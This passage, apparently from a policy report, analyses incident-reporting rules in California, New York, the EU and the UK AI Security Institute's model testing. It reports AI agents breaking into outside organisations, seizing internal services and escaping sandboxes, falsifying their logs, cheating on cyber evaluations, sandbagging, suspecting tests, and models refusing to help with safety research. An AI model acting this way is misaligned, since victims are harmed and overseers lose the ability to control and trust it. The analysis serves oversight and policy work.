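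### Wiener, OpenAI and the 2026 session

SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047," Wiener told Mission Local. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that under the bill, mandatory audits could have started sooner and companies would have had to do more to prevent such incidents. Both claims are plausible, but a stricter law could still have failed to cover the breach if a late amendment had narrowed its definition of an incident.

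On 21 August, OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. SB 53's definition of a frontier model already does not depend on release, and its reporting form already includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, so the extension would mainly help with a model that has not yet passed the computing threshold.

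OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident was more significant. It would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This is a behaviour trigger, and the word "could" suggests that it would include some near misses. But it applies only when a third party's confidential information is at risk. It would not cover the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or the two earlier alarms, which came when OpenAI still had time to prevent the attack.

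By September the proposal was narrower still. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes a duty to notify affected parties when a model gets round another organisation's security controls and "materially" accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. Failed attempts would no longer count. The notice would go to the victim, not the state, although Lehane supports separate federal reporting of other serious incidents. Victims need to know, as the Medicare case showed, but notifying them individually would not show a government that the same model was attacking several organisations.

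Lehane's wording would probably cover the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches and the three incidents that Anthropic found, all of which the developers had disclosed themselves, at least to the victims. It would probably not cover the failed attacks recorded on urlquery.net, the posts on the German wiki or most of the activity on the 55 websites, all of which outsiders had to expose. OpenAI's proposal would therefore mostly have required disclosures that companies were already making.

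OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended on 31 August. The legislature passed two bills on AI auditing, and Newsom signed both, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). SB 813 creates a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. The laws may improve investigations, but they do not widen the duty to report. SB 53's definition of an incident apparently did not change during the session. In November Ziosi still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to secure.

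In the meantime, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI after the breach and later subpoenaed information on model security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. A subpoena can obtain far more information than a short incident report contains. But Bonta knew about the breach only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had disclosed it publicly.

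### What California can adapt without a new definition

Newsom's office responded to the criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law requires regular review only of which models and companies it covers. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Nobody has to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what companies must report, and no agency can change it by regulation.

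Other parts of the law are more promising because they apply before anyone is harmed. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Their published safety frameworks must explain how they manage that risk, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The summaries are probably the state's best existing source of evidence of misalignment, since so many of the 2026 incidents happened inside the companies. Cal OES could ask developers to include counts of sandbox escapes and attempts to evade monitoring, but it could not require them to, because the law leaves the content of the assessments to the developers. The summaries are also confidential, whereas the July 2025 bill would have made developers publish their assessments.

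The safety frameworks could also be used to address misalignment. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, the same as for failing to report an incident. If OpenAI wrote its voluntary rules on disclosing misalignment into the framework it publishes under SB 53, the attorney general could enforce them. But companies may promise less if they know the state can enforce their promises.

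Members of the public, such as an outside researcher or the moderator of a hijacked wiki, can also report incidents to Cal OES. The report must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a victim will seldom know enough about the model to do so. Cal OES must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. Reading public reports carefully could be valuable, since outsiders uncovered three of the six incidents in the previous section's table, and it would not require new legislation.

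The whistleblower rules in California's AI law protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters for misalignment because it allows reports before any harm has happened. But the September amendments removed contractors from the protections, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises how few people qualify. A security engineer who handled OpenAI's June alarm might be covered, while a researcher who came across the agents' message board by chance might not. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but a company does not commit a violation by keeping quiet about an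 event below the reporting threshold.

SB 53 also allows Cal OES to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Even a federal guidance document can qualify, and a developer that chooses to follow it and then fails to comply breaks California law. A federal reporting trigger based on model behaviour could therefore become enforceable in California without a vote by the state legislature. But developers decide whether to use the federal rule, and a company is unlikely to choose a stricter one unless it has to follow it anyway.

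Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised information on the incidents it has reviewed. AI agents repeatedly broke into outside organisations during the year the first report will cover, but the report may contain little or nothing about these break-ins if companies have followed the state's reading of the threshold.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature came closer to making a model's behaviour a trigger for reporting. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 required developers to report critical harm and several kinds of event that might lead to it. These included a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, the theft or escape of a model's weights, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Developers had to report such an event only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased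 risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage.

The Hugging Face breach fits that version much better than it does SB 53. The agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed, so nobody would need to show that a model had deceived anyone. OpenAI could still have argued that the breach did not demonstrate an increased risk of mass harm. A law that requires developers to report certain behaviours only when they demonstrate increased risk leaves developers a good deal of discretion, whichever behaviours it lists.

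Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments appear to have replaced most of the June bill's definition with one like California's. Accounts of RAISE differ on whether it has behaviour triggers, perhaps because some describe the June bill and others the amended law.

New York kept a shorter deadline, which CSIS gives as 72 hours. CSIS also notes that RAISE, unlike most comparable frameworks, has no whistleblower protections. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so if the breach had been reportable, a report would have been due by 27 August under California's rule and by 15 August under New York's, both well before OpenAI told Services Australia. But neither deadline applies to events outside the definition of a reportable incident, so a short deadline does little for misalignment when that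 definition is narrow.

Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law, and Lehane lists it with SB 53 and RAISE among the laws that OpenAI has supported. Lehane wants states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can later adopt, which he calls "reverse federalism". Companies would find one set of rules cheaper to follow than several. For misalignment, convergence is a risk as long as the common standard is California's, because each state that copies its definition makes it harder for any one state to depart from it. Lehane does add that harmonisation should not prevent the rules from changing. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could also override all three state laws on incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

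### The argument over wider triggers

The most detailed proposal for reform is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
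4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Several of these recommendations address failures in the summer of 2026. With better tracing, Hugging Face would have known whose agents had broken in, and a mandatory investigation, unlike METR's, would not have depended on an invitation from OpenAI. The recommendation on near misses is the most important for catching misalignment early, and also the most contested.

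Critics of wider triggers can object that the terms are vague. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition includes events that could have caused harm but did not, so someone must judge what might have happened. Lehane describes misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries. A law that used only those words could cover almost any coding agent that misread an instruction.

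A legislature could replace such general terms with a list of specific acts, such as entering a computer system without authorisation, using credentials that nobody gave the model, disabling monitoring or falsifying logs. A company can check whether these happened without guessing at the model's motives or at the harm that might have followed. OpenAI's August proposal is too narrow, but it shows that a developer is willing to accept a definition based on conduct. A list will miss behaviour that nobody foresaw, so the state would need to revise it regularly, which is a good reason to add the incident definition to the Department of Technology's yearly review.

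The worry about over-reporting is more serious. Axios's figure of tens of thousands of agent security incidents suggests how many reports a broad trigger could produce. Cal OES must review every incident report that a developer submits, and if it received thousands, it might well overlook the few that mattered. Cal OES is therefore reasonable in not wanting every security incident reported.

Reporting rules should probably depend on how far an incident went. Developers could report within days when a model gets into an outside organisation's systems or interferes with its own monitoring, and send counts and short descriptions of less serious cases with the quarterly summaries. OpenAI's alarm of 5 July, when agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, would have required a prompt report. But the 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended,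 so the report would have helped only if the deadline had been much shorter or OpenAI had reported early.

A broad duty could also discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. Anthropic found its three incidents only because it chose to review old test runs. If every discovery brought legal exposure, another company might decide against such a review. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 think-tank proposal, suggests protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. GovAI's sixth recommendation is similar.

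SB 53 already gives some protection to developers that report incidents. It exempts incident reports from public records requests, and it penalises the failure to report an incident rather than the incident itself. But Cal OES may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, so a developer's lawyers would still have reason to be cautious. A safe harbour would have to protect the report but not the conduct it describes, or a company could escape responsibility for a serious breach by reporting it first.

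Protection alone would not persuade a company to look for incidents, so a law with a wider trigger should also include GovAI's recommendation on preserving data and OpenAI's proposal for mandatory monitoring. With all of these in place, a developer would have to keep and examine the evidence, and would lose little by reporting what it found. The objections justify drafting a behaviour trigger carefully and phasing it in, but they do not justify the present threshold. Under that threshold, a model can attack another company and the state may learn of it only if the developer or the victim chooses to disclose it.

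## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

OpenAI told European officials about the Hugging Face breach before it told the public. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, although lawyers disagree about whether this breach counted as one. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, as does most of California's definition. Unlike California, the EU has a specialised regulator, the AI Office, which can demand information from a developer even when no reportable incident has happened.

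### Two duties and one definition

The Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the Act's name for frontier models, to report to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on general-purpose models, so Article 55 is the relevant duty.

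Article 73 may produce few reports for some time. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice announcing draft guidance on the article, gave August 2026 as the article's start date. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has since moved at least one other duty on high-risk systems to December 2027.

Both duties rest on Article 3(49), which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four harms:

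- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 73 uses the language of product safety. It applies to systems "placed on the Union market", and national market surveillance authorities receive the reports, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets out. The draft guidance considers whether harm arose from a system's intended use or from foreseeable misuse, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. This approach suits a product that injures a customer after it is released, but most of the agents in the 2026 incidents had not been released and were being run by their developers or the developers' contractors.

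The four harms also closely match the OECD's definition of an AI incident from the same year, and the Commission says it seeks alignment with the OECD's incident monitor and reporting framework. But the OECD counts harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems, and it counts a series of events as well as a single one. Article 3(49) mentions neither development nor a series of events. If it did, it would more clearly cover models under test, and regulators could more easily treat many small intrusions as one incident. The Act also counts a disruption of critical infrastructure only if it is serious and irreversible, while the OECD counts any disruption.

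Neither definition includes near misses, so on the Act's wording developers have to report only harm that has occurred. They must still plan for harm that might occur, because the systemic risks they have to manage include "reasonably foreseeable negative effects", according to a recital quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*.

### How the Code of Practice and guidance widen it

The EU has partly closed this gap without amending the Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook published in 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its safety chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. When the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the Commission listed loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must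 address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A developer's risk assessment should therefore cover misalignment, but this does not make every loss of control a reportable incident.

The Commission's reporting form for models with systemic risk goes further. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the removal of model weights from the developer's systems. On this reading, a developer would have to report stolen or escaped weights even if nobody was hurt, whereas California requires a report only if there was death or injury. The form has no similar entry for loss of control. If an agent resisted shutdown without breaking into anything, its developer would have to fit the event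 under one of the four original harms.

Only the Act is binding. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) explains that developers can sign the Code or comply with its chapters in another way. The Commission has also issued guidelines that count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that these are not binding either. A company fighting a fine could argue that the Commission has no power to add a fifth harm to the Act's list of four. The Commission could answer that a serious breach normally damages property or infringes rights, so the list already covers it. EU courts would have to decide, and until they do, developers have some legal room not to report cybersecurity breaches.

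The draft guidance on Article 73 mostly narrows the definition. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), it limits reportable breaches of fundamental rights to those that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, which the firm sees as a way to prevent excessive reporting. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that the draft does not address the separate duty in Article 55. The draft still helps show how the Commission reads the four harms.

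### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

The table compares the breach with the four harms and with the additional category on the Commission's form.

| Event | Deadline under Article 73 | Deadline on the form for Article 55 | Does the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | No |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days | Yes |
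| Death | 10 days | 10 days | No |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days | No |
| Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days | Probably not |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days | Arguably |

Under the Act's own wording, the strongest argument for treating the incident as serious is harm to property. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Under the draft guidance, the seriousness of such harm depends on its economic impact and permanence, among other factors. Investigating and cleaning up after an intrusion costs money, but Hugging Face cut off the agents within two days, and copying code leaves the owner's version intact. The argument from fundamental rights is weaker. Theft of personal data might qualify if it affected enough people, but nothing suggests the agents took personal data on a large scale.

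*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The second point is hard to dispute, because a reporting duty triggered by harm depends on what the agents happen to damage. If Hugging Face had stopped the agents at its first server, the models would have been just as misaligned, but OpenAI would have had much less reason to think it had to report the incident.

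Fischer and Presta say the definition arguably does not cover the breach itself, because nobody died or was injured and it did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. They link in support to the article by Bastians and Herbosch, who reach the opposite conclusion about this breach. Fischer and Presta probably have the better argument on the Act's wording alone, but the breach is clearly reportable under the Commission's guidelines and form. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much weight non-binding texts deserve.

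The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during tests. It fits most clearly for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to release, and less clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had outside users in July. The reason for exempting research also seems weaker once an experiment has affected another company. But if a court read the exemption broadly, most of the 2026 incidents would fall outside the Act even with a better definition of a serious incident.

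The five-day deadline could have been more useful than California's 15 days. OpenAI met it for the attack itself, going public a day after it connected the breach to its own agents, but an earlier report might have prevented the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over an internal service. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a report would have been due by 10 July, the day before the attack began. OpenAI could have replied that the takeover was not serious because it happened inside its own network and staff had already repaired the problem.

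### OpenAI's notification and the AI Office's response

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them of their incidents before announcing them, Reuters reported (Foo, 2026). The officials described this as bilateral contact and had not decided whether to follow up formally. The contact does not show that either company accepted a legal duty to report, since a developer may well brief its regulator as a precaution. Google apparently took longer to disclose a similar case. Fischer and Presta report that its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and that Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

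The Hugging Face breach happened shortly before the AI Office could enforce the rules. The duties on general-purpose models had applied since 2025, but the Office gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). If OpenAI had reported its July alarms, the Office could have asked it to stop the tests but could not have forced it to.

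The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler reports that the office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models.

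In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic specifically about the agent attacks. According to Constantin's account of a Euronews report, the two companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to Uuk's summary of reporting by Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also wanted information about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor.

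California's officials treated the breach as a cybersecurity incident below their threshold. The AI Office asked good questions about misalignment, covering containment and monitoring, which would matter even if no outsider had been harmed. It could ask them because Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, and that duty does not depend on the definition of a serious incident.

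Accounts differ on whether the EU has opened a formal investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies in October, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that the AI Office had opened an investigation. If they meant formal proceedings, the Commission contradicts them. Its spokesperson said in early December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. Such proceedings could end in a fine of up to 3% of a company's annual sales.

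Stanciuc also cites people familiar with the matter who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then act without first proving the breach was a serious incident, but it would still have to overcome the research exemption.

More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the EU had not announced any finding or penalty. The AI Office also relies heavily on what the companies tell it. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including their evaluation results. The AI Office can ask its own questions, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation of an incident or routine sharing of its lessons with other developers.

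### Reporting before harm in health and aviation

Some older regimes require reports without waiting for harm. Under the World Health Organization's rules, for example, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to AI in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their framework for deciding which incidents need international attention calls for immediate escalation when a model helps with a mass-casualty weapon, when its weights leave the developer's control, or when the developer loses control of it. They argue that such a trigger makes sense when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the cause and the damage. The Hugging Face breach fits the last condition well, since OpenAI had the agents' records but the intrusion was at Hugging Face.

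Gomez and colleagues tried their framework on ten incidents. In one, a coding agent had researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who rejected its work. The framework produced only an "alert", the middle of its three outcomes, and nobody had identified the agent's operator or model. A trigger based on loss of control before harm occurs is therefore hard to apply when officials don't know whose control the agent escaped. Ten cases are too few to show how often this would happen, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might classify the same incidents differently.

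Aviation rules require investigation as well as notification. Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation requires investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle, looking for causes and leaving punishment to others. An equivalent for AI would need an agreed definition of a near miss. Investigators can measure how close two aircraft came to colliding, but there is no comparable measure of how close an agent came to causing a disaster. As in state law, a list of specific acts would be easier to apply, and under such a list OpenAI's alarms of 27 June and 5 July would probably have been enough to trigger investigations.

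The no-blame principle would be hard to combine with the AI Office's present role, because the same office receives reports and can seek fines. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, act legal notes, but the facts in a report could still help the office find a violation. The EU could send near-miss reports to a separate investigator, as American aviation does with NASA, or offer a safe harbour for near misses. Either arrangement should leave the office free to punish concealment and to stop a dangerous test.

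The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians, according to Wei and Heim. AI developers could have similar channels for on-call engineers, evaluators and outside contractors. After the June alarm, an outside specialist who read a report from OpenAI's on-call staff might have recognised that the agents' conduct was the problem.

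A no-blame rule like aviation's encourages people to be candid, but it cannot make an AI system candid. An aircraft does not tamper with its flight recorder, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified their records. Investigators of AI near misses would therefore need logs that the agents could not alter, direct access to the model, and the right to test it again.

### Adding up small incidents in finance

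Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must combine computer incidents that share a root cause, so several minor failures of the same payment software can become reportable together. Gomez and colleagues list several of DORA's thresholds for a serious incident, including effects on more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours, and costs above €100,000.

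A similar rule would suit AI agents because many of their intrusions are trivial on their own. None of the OpenAI cases that outside researchers uncovered looks like a serious incident under Article 3(49), but together they show a pattern that began in March, four months before the Hugging Face breach.

DORA's thresholds would need changes to work for AI behaviour. Most of them measure damage or disruption, so a hundred intrusions that did no damage would not meet those thresholds even when added together. An AI rule would have to count acts, such as the number of outside systems that a developer's agents entered without authorisation in a month. It would also need a way to count them, and Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated occurrences of the same failure are one incident or many. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, so a regulator could reasonably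 record it as one incident or as many.

Finding a shared root cause is also harder. Engineers can usually trace a payment software failure to a particular component, but when an agent breaks into a stranger's server, the cause may be a tendency it acquired in training, and the developer may not know how. Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents by technical, capability or contextual causes, within set periods. For misalignment, a regulator could start more simply by grouping incidents that involve the same model and the same kind of act, and let investigators work out the cause later.

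Some patterns are visible only when incidents from different companies are compared. For example, the attacks on namesake websites by Claude and an OpenAI model both happened in tests supplied by Irregular. Developers required to add up only their own incidents would have missed this connection, but a regulator that received both reports could have warned Irregular's other customers to check their test environments.

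Gomez and colleagues also suggest a reporting trigger based on an unusual change in the rate of harm. They have in mind continuing problems such as psychological harm to chatbot users, but the idea might also work for agents. A developer could report a sharp rise in the share of test runs in which a model tries to leave its environment. Regulators would need to know the normal rate, and developers hold nearly all the data. Regulators could start from counts like the one Anthropic produced when it reviewed its old test runs, provided that other companies searched their records as thoroughly and used the same definition of an incident.

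## Government model testing: the UK AI Security Institute

California and the EU both rely on developers to report what a model has done, but a government can also test models itself. Britain has done so since 2023 through what is now the UK AI Security Institute, largely to find out whether criminals or hostile states could use AI to cause serious harm. In July 2026, a model in one of the institute's hacking tests attacked a real software project unrelated to the exercise, which was unusually clear evidence of misalignment.

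### A narrower name and a wider programme

Britain founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. UK AISI says it exists to equip governments "with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", a mission that does not single out either misuse or misalignment. It still describes its field as "AI safety and security research", although the new name suggested a turn towards crime and national security.

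UK AISI's publications show that it was interested in misalignment before it took its present name. In May 2024 it reported on tests of models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and of their safeguards against misuse. By August 2024 it was also planning work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting), with a focus on loss of control.

Most of the alignment work came after the renaming. In April 2025 the institute published the first of four posts on AI control, methods that limit the damage a model could do if it were misaligned. In November 2025 it reported on alignment tests of three Claude models. By February 2026 its Alignment Project had £27 million in funding and had chosen 60 research projects to support. By July 2026 a "Control Red Team" was looking for weaknesses in the monitors that frontier companies use on their own models.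 The institute also expanded its work on misuse, with new projects on fraud, cybercrime and AI-generated images of child abuse.

The list of publications is evidence against a strong form of mission lock-in, since an agency with "Security" in its name expanded its alignment research within a year or so. The list doesn't show how the institute divides its staff and money, though, and misuse may still take the larger share. The institute's broad mission probably helped it expand this research, as did its status as a research organisation inside a government department, because it could take up a new subject without waiting for a legislature to amend a definition. The drawback of that status is that the institute can advise ministers and developers about a dangerous model but can't order anyone to withdraw it.

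### How a misuse test and a propensity test work

To find out, for example, whether a model would help an amateur carry out a cyberattack, specialists first write test tasks. Testers then draw out the model's best performance, a step known as elicitation, by giving it good instructions, tools, repeated attempts and plenty of computing power. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps on computing power changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents can solve.

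Testers need a human comparison to interpret the scores. They can ask experts to do the same tasks, or give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary sources such as a search engine. The difference between the two groups' results, often called uplift, estimates how much the model adds to the threat. A model may answer difficult questions about pathogens and still provide little uplift if the answers are easy to find elsewhere.

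Other testers attack the safeguards, looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. According to the UK government, the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, though every system they tested was still vulnerable. Together, these steps let testers estimate how much dangerous help a determined person could get.

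In a propensity evaluation, testers give the model an ordinary job and an opportunity to misbehave. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four frontier models tested, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to engage with the safety work. Misuse testers would try to get past a refusal, but here the refusals were themselves a finding, because a model that declines to help with safety research can hold it back without sabotaging it.

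### What carries over to misalignment

Access to models is probably the institute's most valuable asset. It began pre-release testing in late 2023 or early 2024, and has since formed partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers trust it enough to switch off their misuse filters for its tests. Work on misalignment also requires access to a model's full written reasoning and, ideally, to information about its training. The institute had the full reasoning for its October 2026 study of the July incident, but not the training information, so it could only suggest why the model had behaved as it did. Extending an existing agreement should be easier than negotiating a new one. But cooperation is voluntary, and a company may be less willing to help investigate its own model's behaviour than to help investigate what criminals might do with it.

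The institute's secure computing is also reusable, though it needs changes. Misuse tests mainly have to protect the model and the dangerous results from outsiders, while misalignment tests also have to contain a model that may try to exceed its limits. In April 2026 UK AISI described placing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running untrusted software. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was a security problem, and it also undermined the tests, because an agent that knows it is at a testing institute can guess that it is being tested.

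The test software needs the fewest changes. Inspect, which the institute released publicly in 2024, runs evaluations and can score an answer about chemistry or a coding agent's honesty. The institute later added Inspect Scout and Transect, two tools for analysing transcripts of agents' work. These are especially useful for misalignment because a good score doesn't show how the model obtained it. On 21 July 2026 the institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The scores alone would have made the cheating models look more capable, and only the transcripts showed that they had broken the rules.

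Cyber specialists can move easily to misalignment work, because a misaligned agent that breaks into a computer uses much the same techniques as a human intruder. The institute can also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre, which the UK government lists among its close partners. Biologists are harder to redeploy. They can judge whether a misaligned model could make a weapon, but their training helps little in deciding whether a coding agent has falsified its records. The institute's two biology papers of October 2026, on safeguards for protein models and on whether coding agents can rebuild biological software, are mainly about misuse.

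Skill in elicitation helps with part of the misalignment problem. A model might deliberately underperform on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute has compared ten methods of detecting it. Elicitation also helps testers find out how well a model could evade a monitor if it tried.

The same skill can spoil a propensity evaluation, which has to measure the model's ordinary conduct rather than its best effort. If testers switch off the filters, set a nearly impossible task and press the model to keep going, they learn what it does under pressure but not how often it would do the same when customers use it. OpenAI found that its models attacked outside systems far less often with the instructions and software used in its products, which suggests that the difference can be very large. A government that wants both measurements will usually have to run separate tests.

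### What a clean record is worth

Capability and propensity evaluations also differ in what their results can prove. One success in a thousand attempts is enough to show that a model can carry out an attack, but a model that shows no misconduct in a thousand propensity tests could still misbehave later.

Let *p* be the probability that a model misbehaves in any one run, and assume that runs are independent. The probability of seeing no misconduct in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the 95% upper bound, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

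*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is about 0.3%. A model that misbehaved in 0.3% of runs would still have a one in twenty chance of passing the test. If customers then ran the model 10 million times, its clean record would be compatible with up to about 30,000 bad events, though the true number could be zero and most of the events might be minor. To reduce the bound to one expected event in 10 million runs, testers would need about 30 million clean runs, which is hardly feasible when each run is a long agent task.

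Testers can find more failures per run by designing scenarios to elicit misbehavior, and a developer can learn from those failures. But the resulting failure rate is no longer an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use, so testers have to choose between finding rare problems and measuring how common they are.

The calculation is also too optimistic if runs resemble one another. A thousand runs, ten on each of 100 scenarios, may provide little more information than 100 independent trials, for which the upper bound is 3%. And the bound applies to real use only if the tests resemble real use. A very large test of single agents on solvable tasks would have revealed little about OpenAI's agents in July, which had impossible tasks and a shared message board.

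### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness makes tests less like real use, and more runs don't solve the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two suspicions a model may have. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more freely, since nobody would be hurt, and the test would overstate the danger. If the model instead thinks researchers are checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger.

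The second kind of suspicion has become very common in some models. The institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. On the pessimistic assumption that a model's behavior in those cases doesn't show how it would behave elsewhere, only 40 of 1,000 clean runs would count as evidence. The upper bound would rise from 0.3% to about 7%, or roughly 700,000 bad events in 10 million runs.

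The real situation is probably better than this, because a model can mention the possibility of a test and still act as it otherwise would. But the model may also have suspected a test in some of the other 4% of cases without leaving any written sign of it. According to the December report, frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked.

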